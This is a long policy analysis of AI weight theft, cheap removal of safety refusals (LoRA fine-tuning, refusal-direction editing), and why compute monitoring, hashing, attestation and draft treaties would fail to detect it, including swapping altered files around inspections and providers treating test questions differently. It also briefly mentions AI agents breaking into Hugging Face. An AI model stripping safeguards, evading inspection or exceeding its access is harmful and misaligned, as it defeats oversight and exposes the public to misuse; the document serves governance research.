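| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
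| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production | 8 |

Limiting how fast data can leave slows theft because the files are so large. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each is 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which takes about four and a half hours to send at a billion bits per second but more than 18 days at ten million. A thief who first compressed the weights to 4 bits each would cut both times to a quarter. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would interfere with legitimate work.

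Strong security against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Good software security, for example, won't stop an employee who takes a bribe. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for attackers in the top two categories, so a company that prepares for criminals may overlook them.

RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, but a determined attacker can try many times. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. RAND says its scores may underestimate the threat, because many government experts said most attacks by well-funded states never become public.

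The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply on the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. By 2026, a group had published a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for that level.

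### The level developers say they meet

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (RAND's level 3), while others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations if its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The measures are meant to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The evaluation gave the developer 0% for setting measurable security thresholds.

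Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model could be, defines a set of protections called ASL-3 that includes a security standard for the weights. Anthropic says it began applying ASL-3 to relevant models in May 2025. On 14 May, it narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the attackers it is meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

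In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's level 3. Its sources were two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that neither fully meets level 3.

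The strongest support comes from Anthropic. Gupta reports that in an August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the level required. Newsit's Greek report *OpenAI και Anthropic* says OpenAI told the Financial Times that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them, but mentions no reply from OpenAI about which level it meets.

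Better security would slow the companies down. Rosen said it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access.

If these accounts are right, a state is the thief most likely to succeed. It could easily afford the few thousand dollars that removing refusals might cost, and it could hire engineers to get the model running. It might also keep the model secret, since publishing it would give its rivals the same abilities. Other thieves would have less reason to keep it secret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that someone who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model at scale.

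### Known leaks

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports from March 2023 on LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, and from January 2024 on a model by the French company Mistral that reportedly came close to GPT-4. Both companies also publish models openly, so neither case shows what would happen if someone stole a model its developer meant to keep closed.

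The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's count if the two earlier cases were leaks by people with legitimate access rather than break-ins. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state that stole a model would have strong reason to hide it.

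No confirmed theft of a closed model's weights seems to have come to light in 2026 either, but attackers have broken into companies that handle models. Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the second breach, criminals reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and "other AI-related data", though the company did not mention weights.

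Distillation is a separate problem from weight theft. Someone collects a large number of a model's outputs and trains another model on them. OpenAI says it disrupted a distillation campaign that began on 1 July 2026 and tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core group of the accounts involved to people associated with Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. This is OpenAI's accusation against a competitor. The campaign did not obtain any weights, and a distilled copy may be weaker than the original. But the copy has only the safeguards its new developer chooses to give it, so there may be no refusals to remove.

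### How far results from open models apply

No published experiment appears to have removed safety training from a copy of a leading closed model's weights. Outside researchers do not have the weights, and the developers have not published such a test. The claim that a thief could remove the refusals cheaply is therefore based on other evidence.

The closest evidence on stolen weights comes from experiments with paid fine-tuning services. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's service. Murphy and colleagues did the same with three other closed models. But those three models are now old, and the services handled the engineering out of the researchers' view, whereas a thief would have to do it.

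The official British and American testers who compared Kimi K3 with closed models switched off the closed models' external safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, confirms that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. Such tests measure how well a model can hack once the filters are gone, not how hard it is to remove the refusals in its weights.

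Helpful-only versions show that a leading model can work without refusals, but not that removing refusals is cheap, because the developer may have left safety training out of a separate copy instead of undoing it.

Closed developers may have stronger protections that they have not published, but there is little reason to expect this because the published ones held up poorly in outside tests. Closed developers also use the training methods that produce the mechanisms researchers have found in open models. A thief could probably remove the refusals from a closed model within days of getting it running, but this is an inference. A developer could test it by timing the removal on its own model, then publish the result.

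## Whether inspectors could detect the removal

An agreement that permits a powerful model only if it refuses dangerous requests needs a way to detect when the refusals have been removed. Removal takes from 45 minutes for a prepared person with a 70-billion-weight model to several days for a newcomer. Inspectors could reliably step in before anyone used the altered model only if they detected the change in less time than the removal took. Most published plans for checking AI agreements rely on monitoring the computers used for training, but removing refusals needs very little computing.

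### Monitoring compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. A US order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither threshold covers the computation used to run a finished model.

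Volkov's 45-minute job used one A100, whose peak speed is 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. It therefore took at most

45 × 60 × 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

This is about 12 million times less than the European threshold. The real figure is lower, because chips rarely sustain their peak speed.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to enforce rules on large training runs. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory and record a hash of them, a short number that changes if any part of the weights changes. The chip's owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against those records. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that owners couldn't hide any.

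The design works well for the runs it targets. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspecting about 771 of them a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimates that covering the whole world would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

A 45-minute job would almost certainly escape. The chance that a chip saves even one snapshot during the job is

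1 − e<sup>−0.1 × 45/1440</sup> ≈ 0.3%

so inspectors who checked every chip every month would still miss nearly all such jobs. Shavit deliberately leaves fine-tuning out of the design, and accepts that people can copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer chips. Even if the design did cover fine-tuning, 30 days is nearly a thousand times as long as 45 minutes.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It leaves out smaller uses, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing and partly because methods based on sampling and approximation struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, and inspectors can account for its work to within 1%. The unexplained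 7,200 GPU-hours would be enough for 9,600 jobs that each use one GPU for 45 minutes.

Monitors also have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) claims, based on a single analysis, that public information can reveal a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips. It adds that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more. Removing refusals takes one chip for a 70-billion-weight model and at least about 18 for Kimi K3.

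Even a monitor who noticed the job would still have to work out its purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade detection. Telling one fine-tuning job from another is much harder. A company that teaches a model to draft contracts uses the same chips and software as someone removing its refusals, and only the training examples differ. Refusal-direction editing would not show up as training.

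Cloud companies could check who their customers are, but short jobs would attract little attention. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a cloud company would raise a warning when a customer's total chip-hours reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. Renting one chip for 45 minutes would not trigger it.

### The European one-third rule

Under European guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission says this excludes most fine-tuning.

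According to the law firm Freshfields, modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it should instead use a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others. One A100 at peak speed would need about 340 years to reach the higher figure, which is about 4 million times the compute of the 45-minute job. The lower figure is about 40,000 times that job's compute. The highest estimate for removing Kimi K3's refusals, 160 GPU-hours, is at most 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP on A100s, and the higher figure is more than 18,000 times that.

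Compute is a poor measure of the changes the rule is meant to cover. Freshfields says the Commission wants to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and assumes that such a change has occurred when the compute used for a modification exceeds the one-third threshold. But removing refusals can greatly increase the risk of misuse with almost no compute.

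The threshold applies only to outsiders. Any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so a developer can't escape its duties by calling a fine-tuned version a new model. Someone who downloads the model and removes its refusals stays below the threshold and takes on none of them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that, for most models, a modifier who crossed the threshold would owe only documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy, all limited to the modification. A modifier who crossed it with a systemic-risk model would owe the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

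### Testing or fingerprinting a copy

Inspectors with access to a model could test it with a standard set of harmful requests, but the result would apply only to the copy they tested, on that day. A holder who has removed the refusals can keep the original file, load it before the inspectors arrive and switch back to the modified one when they leave.

Someone testing through a company's public service also can't see which model answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines ways a provider could cheat, such as sending only some requests to a different model or recognising test questions and treating them differently. Baker and colleagues add that such tests miss any model a company uses only in private.

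Inspectors could also compare weights. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes fingerprints that identify a model by its distinctive features. These can be statistics of its weights, its internal activity or its answers to chosen prompts. Methods that use the weights need full access to them and may be impractical for very large models.

A hash shows whether two files are identical. A fingerprint measures similarity, so it can still match an altered copy and help to show that one model descends from another. Neither is enough to detect every way of removing refusals. A LoRA add-on is a separate file, so a hash of the original weights would still match. Someone can also erase the refusal direction while the model is running, which changes no weights file. The table shows what an inspector could expect to see in each case.

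| What the holder has done | Refusal test | Hash of the main weights file | Similarity fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the refusals out of the weights | Fails | Changed | Probably matches |
| Loaded a LoRA add-on | Fails | Unchanged | Probably matches |
| Erased the refusal direction while running | Fails | Unchanged | Probably matches |
| Compressed the model and kept its refusals | Passes | Changed | Probably matches |
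| Hidden an altered copy elsewhere | Passes | Unchanged | Matches |

Of the three methods, a refusal test is the best for judging a copy that inspectors can access. A hash would give a false alarm for an ordinary compressed copy. None of the three helps with a hidden copy, so inspectors would have to monitor every copy continuously.

### What continuous assurance would take

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring how people use a model means knowing about every running copy and keeping each one under the agreed oversight. This would require chips or data centres to prove which weights they run, owners to keep reliable records of all training jobs, and a way to stop people copying the model.

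Some chips can already provide part of the proof inspectors would need. A trusted execution environment is an area of a chip where a program runs shielded from the rest of the computer. The chip can issue a signed statement, called a remote attestation, that a particular program is running there unmodified. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses these attestations to let an auditor confirm a model's safety test results without seeing the model. The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker, which could be difficult if the maker is based in a rival country.

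Attestation is weakest when the inspected party owns the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that trusted execution environments are not designed to withstand someone with physical access. Shavit thinks inspectors could catch most physical tampering afterwards, because it usually damages the chip in ways that are hard to hide, but they would again need to know where the chips are. The attestation would also have to cover everything loaded alongside the weights, since a LoRA add-on or a modified program could remove the refusals without changing the main weights file.

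Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer would remove the need to trust chips. Researchers have demonstrated them on small models, but according to Ansari's September paper, producing them for leading models takes far too much time and computing to be practical.

For records of training jobs, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit on a data centre's connections to the outside world and record a hash of everything that passed. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and demand the original data, which a separate secure facility would check against the owner's account. Both sides could watch the hashes through passive optical splitters, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check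 k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Checking 3,200 records would give inspectors a 96% chance of catching an owner who had falsified one record in a thousand. If only one in a million were false, the chance would be 0.3%, and inspectors would need to check about 3 million records to reach 95%. The device would also miss an altered model that never left the building, and it would not cover chips outside the monitored data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not built one.

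Preventing copies is the hardest part. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep a model's weights inside one or a few monitored data centres. The security would have to hold against the operator and its government, which is harder than keeping thieves out, and the leading developers reportedly already struggle to keep thieves out. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could read them. This can't work for a model that has already been published, since anyone may hold an unencrypted copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) agrees that controls on copying are needed to prevent hidden replicas, but says full control built into chips isn't yet available for most hardware.

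The table shows how close each measure is to use.

| Measure | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person or by video | Usable now. Shows where chips are, not what they run |
| Cloud companies' records of rented chips | Usable now, but excludes privately owned chips |
| Attesting which weights produced each answer | Research stage. None of the four large providers Ansari examined sells it |
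| Signed safety test results | Research stage. Providers sell only unsigned reports |
| Proving what a training run did | Research stage |
| Hashing all data centre traffic | A published design |
| Keeping weights inside a data centre | Estimated in 2024 to need one to five years of work |

The video entry relies on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which rates remote video inspection as relatively established. Ansari's ratings are one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the twenty in the September paper and gave five of them the same rating.

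Ansari notes that Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning cryptographically. The signature lets the company check that returned text hasn't been altered, but an outsider can't use it to confirm which weights produced the answer. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that proving a deployed model is the one evaluators tested was one to four years away. Controls built into chips would take longer. Ansari's April paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely, so if work began now, they would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

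### Discovery after the fact

Inspectors might not learn of a removal until its results appear. Altered copies posted on public sites are the easiest to find. They now tend to appear within days of a model's release, so someone who searched daily would soon learn that a model's refusals were gone. 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and read through the accounts of 15 prolific producers. Watching known accounts would not be enough, because 61% of producers had published only one altered model.

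A search of public uploads finds only models that people chose to share, so it would miss a model whose refusals were removed for private use. An upload at most identifies who runs the account, and it provides little evidence about a government's involvement. Of the altered models 10a Labs found, 38% started as Chinese models, but it attributes this to the wide use of those models.

Finding an altered copy doesn't undo the alteration either, because repackaged copies remain elsewhere. Only 24% of the producers 10a Labs found also repackage models, so acting against producers would miss most of the people who spread the copies.

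Misuse might reveal a removal only much later, or never. Scher and Thiergart think a powerful model's economic effects could reveal it, but that its use in hacking or AI development may be hard to detect. An investigator would also have to find the modified copy and show that it had contributed to the misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes monitoring the misuse of modified open models as a continuing challenge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users have neither the skill nor a reason to remove safeguards, and highly motivated people are the greater concern. These people also have the most reason to hide what they have done.

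Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that within a year governments could set them up, with protections such as guaranteed asylum, and interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knew of a violation independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, a secret training project with 200 staff would have a 98% chance of exposure. If three people removed a model's refusals, the chance would be 6%.

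### What each channel shows about a state, a company and an individual

The channels differ as much in whom they can expose as in how fast they work.

| Channel | Detection time | State party | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | 30 days in Shavit's design, for large runs only | Large runs on tracked chips | The same, and its cloud rentals | Almost nothing |
| Test or hash of a copy | Until the next inspection | The copy it presents | The copy it presents or sells access to | Nothing, unless police seize the machine |
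| Attestation | Possibly minutes, if it existed | Unreliable while the state controls the machines | What its monitored machines run | Nothing on a home computer |
| Public uploads | Days | Very little | Altered models it publishes | Altered models posted under an account |
| Misuse | Unpredictable, possibly never | Little, since it is hard to attribute | Misuse by customers or staff | Misuse that police trace back |
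| Whistleblowers | Unpredictable | Projects with many staff | Projects with many staff | Little, because few people know |

A state is the hardest party to check, because it can control the data centre and the staff. Ansari's September paper rates none of its twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Intelligence agencies might still discover that a government has an altered model, and Baker and colleagues point out that these agencies can work without the government's consent. But other countries would find that evidence hard to confirm, so it may not settle a dispute.

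A government can check a company more easily, because it can demand records and punish false ones. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate counts as a sign of guilt. Customers can also test whatever model the company offers them. But a small team inside the company could make an altered copy for its own use and leave little in the records.

When an individual removes the safety training, the channels reveal little until that person publishes the model or causes harm. Checking earlier would mean monitoring people's own computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that any authority could cover all consumer hardware. Inspectors therefore cannot check models small enough to run on a home computer, and people alter small models most often.

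## What this means for agreements that allow training but require safeguards

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would allow large training runs under a licence, and a licence could require the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. That condition would restrain people who use the model through its developer's service much more than it would restrain anyone who holds the weights. The argument has four steps:

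1. The agreement lets a party finish and keep a model with dangerous abilities, provided that the model carries safeguards.
2. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards within minutes to days.
3. Inspectors can't notice the removal in that time.
4. The safeguards therefore give other countries almost no warning. The decisive event is the end of training, because from then on the party can have an unrestricted model whenever it wants one.

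Removal time corresponds to breakout time in nuclear agreements, which is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to break its commitments.

### How well each step holds

The argument applies only to models that are dangerous once they stop refusing, and not every large model is. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and still judged it to be below its High level in both. An agreement that let a party keep that model in August 2025 would have risked little, even if its refusals were removed. But larger Llama models had more usable dangerous capability after their safety training was removed, and Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network. Agreements that allow stronger models will therefore allow more models that are dangerous without their safeguards.

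There is strong evidence that safety training can be removed quickly from published models. Experiments cover models with up to 405 billion weights, but the published times stop at 70 billion, and the costs for larger models are extrapolations. For the leading closed models, quick removal is an inference from the similarity of their training to that of published models.

A party that trained the model itself may have nothing to remove, because it could keep a copy from before safety training or repeat the later training stages without the refusals. Anthropic already keeps helpful-only versions of its models for its own tests. Removal time can therefore be zero for such a party, and the decisive event is then the end of pre-training.

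Inspectors can't currently notice a switch to an unrestricted model in time, but that could change. Chips that continuously proved which weights they were running could reveal a switch within minutes, if inspectors knew of every chip. On the estimates described earlier, such controls would not be widespread before about 2032. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that methods for catching secret violations don't prevent open ones. Even with better technology, a government could announce that it was leaving the agreement and use its unrestricted model the same day.

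An objection to the fourth step is that removing refusals harms nobody until someone uses the altered model. The warning that other countries get is

warning time = removal time + time needed to cause harm − detection time

Suppose, with invented figures, that removal takes two days and inspectors learn of it 30 days after it begins. If the holder of the weights then spends one day hacking into a weakly defended company, the attack ends 27 days before the inspectors find out. If the holder wants to make a biological weapon and needs six months in a laboratory, the inspectors have about five months to step in. The argument is therefore much stronger for hacking than for slow physical projects, although a more capable model might shorten the laboratory work.

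Training gives inspectors far more to look for, because a leading pre-training run needs buildings and electricity for tens of thousands of chips or more. But if inspectors discover a forbidden run after it has ended, the model will already be finished. Shavit's design aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, which would be too late for this purpose. Inspectors get useful warning only if parties must seek approval before a run starts or if someone monitors the chips during the run.

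### The party, its customers, a thief and the public

Required safeguards do least to restrain the party that agrees to them, but they still have some value. Most of a company's employees don't need the weights, so they can use the model through an internal service with filters and records. An employee who wants help with something dangerous has to get past these controls or persuade a colleague who has access to the weights. A written requirement also gives whistleblowers a specific violation to report, such as an unrestricted copy in a government laboratory, which would otherwise break no rule.

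Safeguards work best against people who use a hosted service, because the operator keeps the weights and can update the safeguards or cut a customer off. Customers may still try to remove refusals through a paid fine-tuning service, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the operator can detect the attempt and revoke the fine-tuned model. Detection can fail, as the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, but the operator can repair a failure. Anthropic did so when it closed off its contractors' unfiltered route to Mythos Preview on the day it learned of it.

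Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get the external safeguards, and can remove the safeguards trained into the model within days of getting it running. An agreement that requires safeguards but not security would therefore protect poorly against theft. Security at Anthropic and OpenAI is reportedly at or just below RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups but not leading state agencies. The party that trained a stolen model may have kept every promise about refusals even though the dangerous ability has spread, so the agreement would have to treat poor security itself as a breach.

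Publishing the weights gives everyone the same powers as someone who steals them, along with documentation and software. Altered copies of new models now appear within about three days on average. The refusals still matter to people who download the original and never look for an altered version, and to companies that adapt a model and could weaken its refusals by accident. Licence terms add little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

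| Who has access | What they hold | How long refusals last against them | Requirement that restrains them most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party that trained the model | Weights and every earlier copy | Possibly no time at all | Limits on what it may train |
| Users of a hosted service | Answers only | As long as the operator keeps repairing them | Filters, monitoring and account controls |
| A thief | Weights | Hours to days after getting the model running | Security for the weights |
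| The public after an open release | Weights and supporting software | Days, until an altered copy appears | Limits on what the model can do |

### Four other requirements and the evidence they yield

An agreement can limit training itself. Of the four requirements, this one most restrains a party that intends to cheat with its own model, because the party never gets a model that is dangerous without safeguards. A breach leaves physical evidence, such as an undeclared building full of chips, or chips whose use doesn't match the owner's records.

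The MIRI draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Inspectors would have to prove that the run happened, but not its purpose. Purpose is hard to prove with fine-tuning, since a job that removes refusals looks like any other small job.

The drawbacks are serious, and Scher and colleagues list many of them. The world would give up some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also misuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, although Scher and colleagues expect a greater danger of authoritarian rule if nobody stops the race.

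Requiring developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data costs much less, since this added under 1% to the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering protects to some extent against all four groups, including a party that would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it, though that is a small obstacle for a government with its own biologists. Filtering also does little against hacking.

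Inspectors could search the training data for a list of specialist terms, as the filter does, to find a breach. They could also test the finished model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, but a party could pass that test by hiding the knowledge with an unlearning method. To detect hidden knowledge, inspectors could fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated text, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and see whether its test score jumps. The result would apply only to the copy that the party handed over.

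Another option is to forbid open release above some level of ability and require the developer to host the model under strong security. This keeps external safeguards in place for ordinary users and makes theft harder, but it doesn't restrain the operator. If the weights appear in public, a fingerprint can link them to the original. That is good evidence that security failed, but it doesn't show whether someone stole or leaked them. If a rival state has a copy and keeps it private, there may be no evidence.

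Hosting also makes customers dependent on a few companies. Strong security slows those companies down, and RAND's strictest level may need government help.

Finally, an agreement could require developers to test the worst-case modified version of a model before any release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The simplest version of the test, removing the model's refusals, costs a newcomer roughly $1,800 for a 70-billion-weight model, so a developer could hardly claim to be unable to afford it. Reproducing what a determined attacker could do costs more, since OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget.

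Such a test gives unusually good evidence when the model is open, because anyone can repeat it on exactly the same weights and compare the result with the developer's report. Repeating the test can expose a developer who cheated, but a released model can't be recalled, so an agreement would need an independent tester to check the result before release.

A passing result also goes out of date, because people will later have better tools and training methods. If each new model only has to be about as dangerous as the last, danger can still grow slowly. The agreement would need a fixed ceiling on risk, as OpenAI's own recommendation to judge absolute risk implies.

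*MAIAM* proposes that regulators sort models into three tiers of access, and treats safeguards that survive deliberate fine-tuning as a point in a model's favour. Models that fail would get the narrowest access in their tier, or move provisionally to a more restricted tier. No published defence survives a determined attempt to remove safeguards, so nearly every capable model would fail. Testers would learn more from measuring how dangerous a model is once its safeguards are removed.

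| Requirement | Whom it restrains | Main cost | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Everyone, including the party | Lost benefits, intrusive monitoring | Undeclared chips, false records, an unapproved run |
| Filtered training data | Everyone, but states only weakly | Small, with little protection against hacking | Banned material in the data, or hidden knowledge that returns |
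| Hosting only, with strong security | Users and thieves | Slower work, dependence on a few companies | Weights found outside, if the thief lets them be found |
| Tests of the worst modified version | Anyone who would get the weights | Specialist staff and time | A public file that does worse than the developer reported |

### Rules that already exist

The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help them comply with the Act, and Mistral, the French developer of open models, reportedly did. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code advises developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release. It acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing its weights, so it focuses on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who build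 on the model.

The right time to add safeguards to an open model is before release. How long the protection lasts depends on which safeguards the developer chooses. Refusals may last a few days, while a limit on what the model knows lasts much longer.

European law does much less to regulate the person who alters the model. Removing refusals takes far less compute than the one-third threshold described in the last section. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this gap a regulatory blind spot. It also notes that a company that deploys a modified model can still face claims under the EU's revised product liability rules. Those rules give businesses a reason to be careful, but they don't cover someone who runs an altered copy at home for private misuse.

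California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took another approach by extending the original developer's duties to some altered versions of its model. Such a rule gives developers a reason to find out what their models can do without refusals. It also makes them answer for the actions of people they can't supervise, which is a strong incentive not to publish weights at all.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American lawmakers proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A developer can switch off a service it runs but not a copy on someone else's computer, so a kill switch, like other external safeguards, works only for users of a hosted service.

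### The MIRI draft treaty

The MIRI draft treaty relies on limits rather than safeguards. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also cap further training of a finished model at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the treaty would ban training either model today.

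*How to Catch a GPU* compares the thresholds in eight proposals for AI agreements. Four give figures, and MIRI's is the only one with a hard ceiling on post-training. Of the other three, one would ban training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and two would regulate runs from 10<sup>25</sup> and ban those above 10<sup>27</sup>. Under those two, a party could train a model with about 200 times the compute used for gpt-oss-120b. If models of that scale are dangerous without safeguards, both agreements would depend heavily on safeguards that the party can remove.

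The lower MIRI thresholds would not catch the removal of refusals either:

| Job | FLOP | How far below the monitoring threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning away Llama 3 70B's refusals | At most 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | About 12,000 times |
| The same for Kimi K3, highest estimate | At most 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | About 55 times |
| The longest *Deep Ignorance* attack, scaled to a trillion weights | About 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | About 4 times |

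The last row suggests that a party could, without approval, put as much effort into restoring filtered knowledge to a very large model as *Deep Ignorance* did with a small one.

The draft would also let anyone own up to 16 H100 chips, or others of equal speed, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the peak speed given in the draft, they perform 1.584 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so the Kimi K3 job would take them about three hours, while reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about two years of non-stop work. The limit is therefore well designed to stop anyone from secretly training a large model, but it doesn't stop them from altering an existing one. Sixteen H100s have slightly too little memory for Kimi K3 even at 4 bits per weight, but the limit counts only speed, so it would allow chips of the same speed with more memory.

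It is unclear whether editing the refusal direction counts as training. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises the model's weights by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. LoRA fits that definition, but the edit may not, because it changes the weights using a direction that someone has already worked out.

This is deliberate, because Scher and colleagues want to stop before dangerous models exist. They write that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe simply by being used, governments would have to control its use as well as training, with much more intrusive measures. Their draft doesn't include such measures, so it works only if countries sign it before anyone finishes a model that dangerous. If one already existed when the treaty began, its owner could keep it, and the rules would do little about an altered copy.

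The thresholds also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run at the permitted 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. To slow this down, the draft would ban research that makes AI more efficient or more capable. This ban is probably the draft's most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they regret the need for it.

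### What the United States and China would have to accept

No treaty of this kind would work without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. They judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they propose working toward one in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

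The two governments would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would approve inspections at short notice and act by consensus. Either government could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own intelligence services, but a country whose inspection was blocked would then have to persuade the world with evidence that it may not want to publish.

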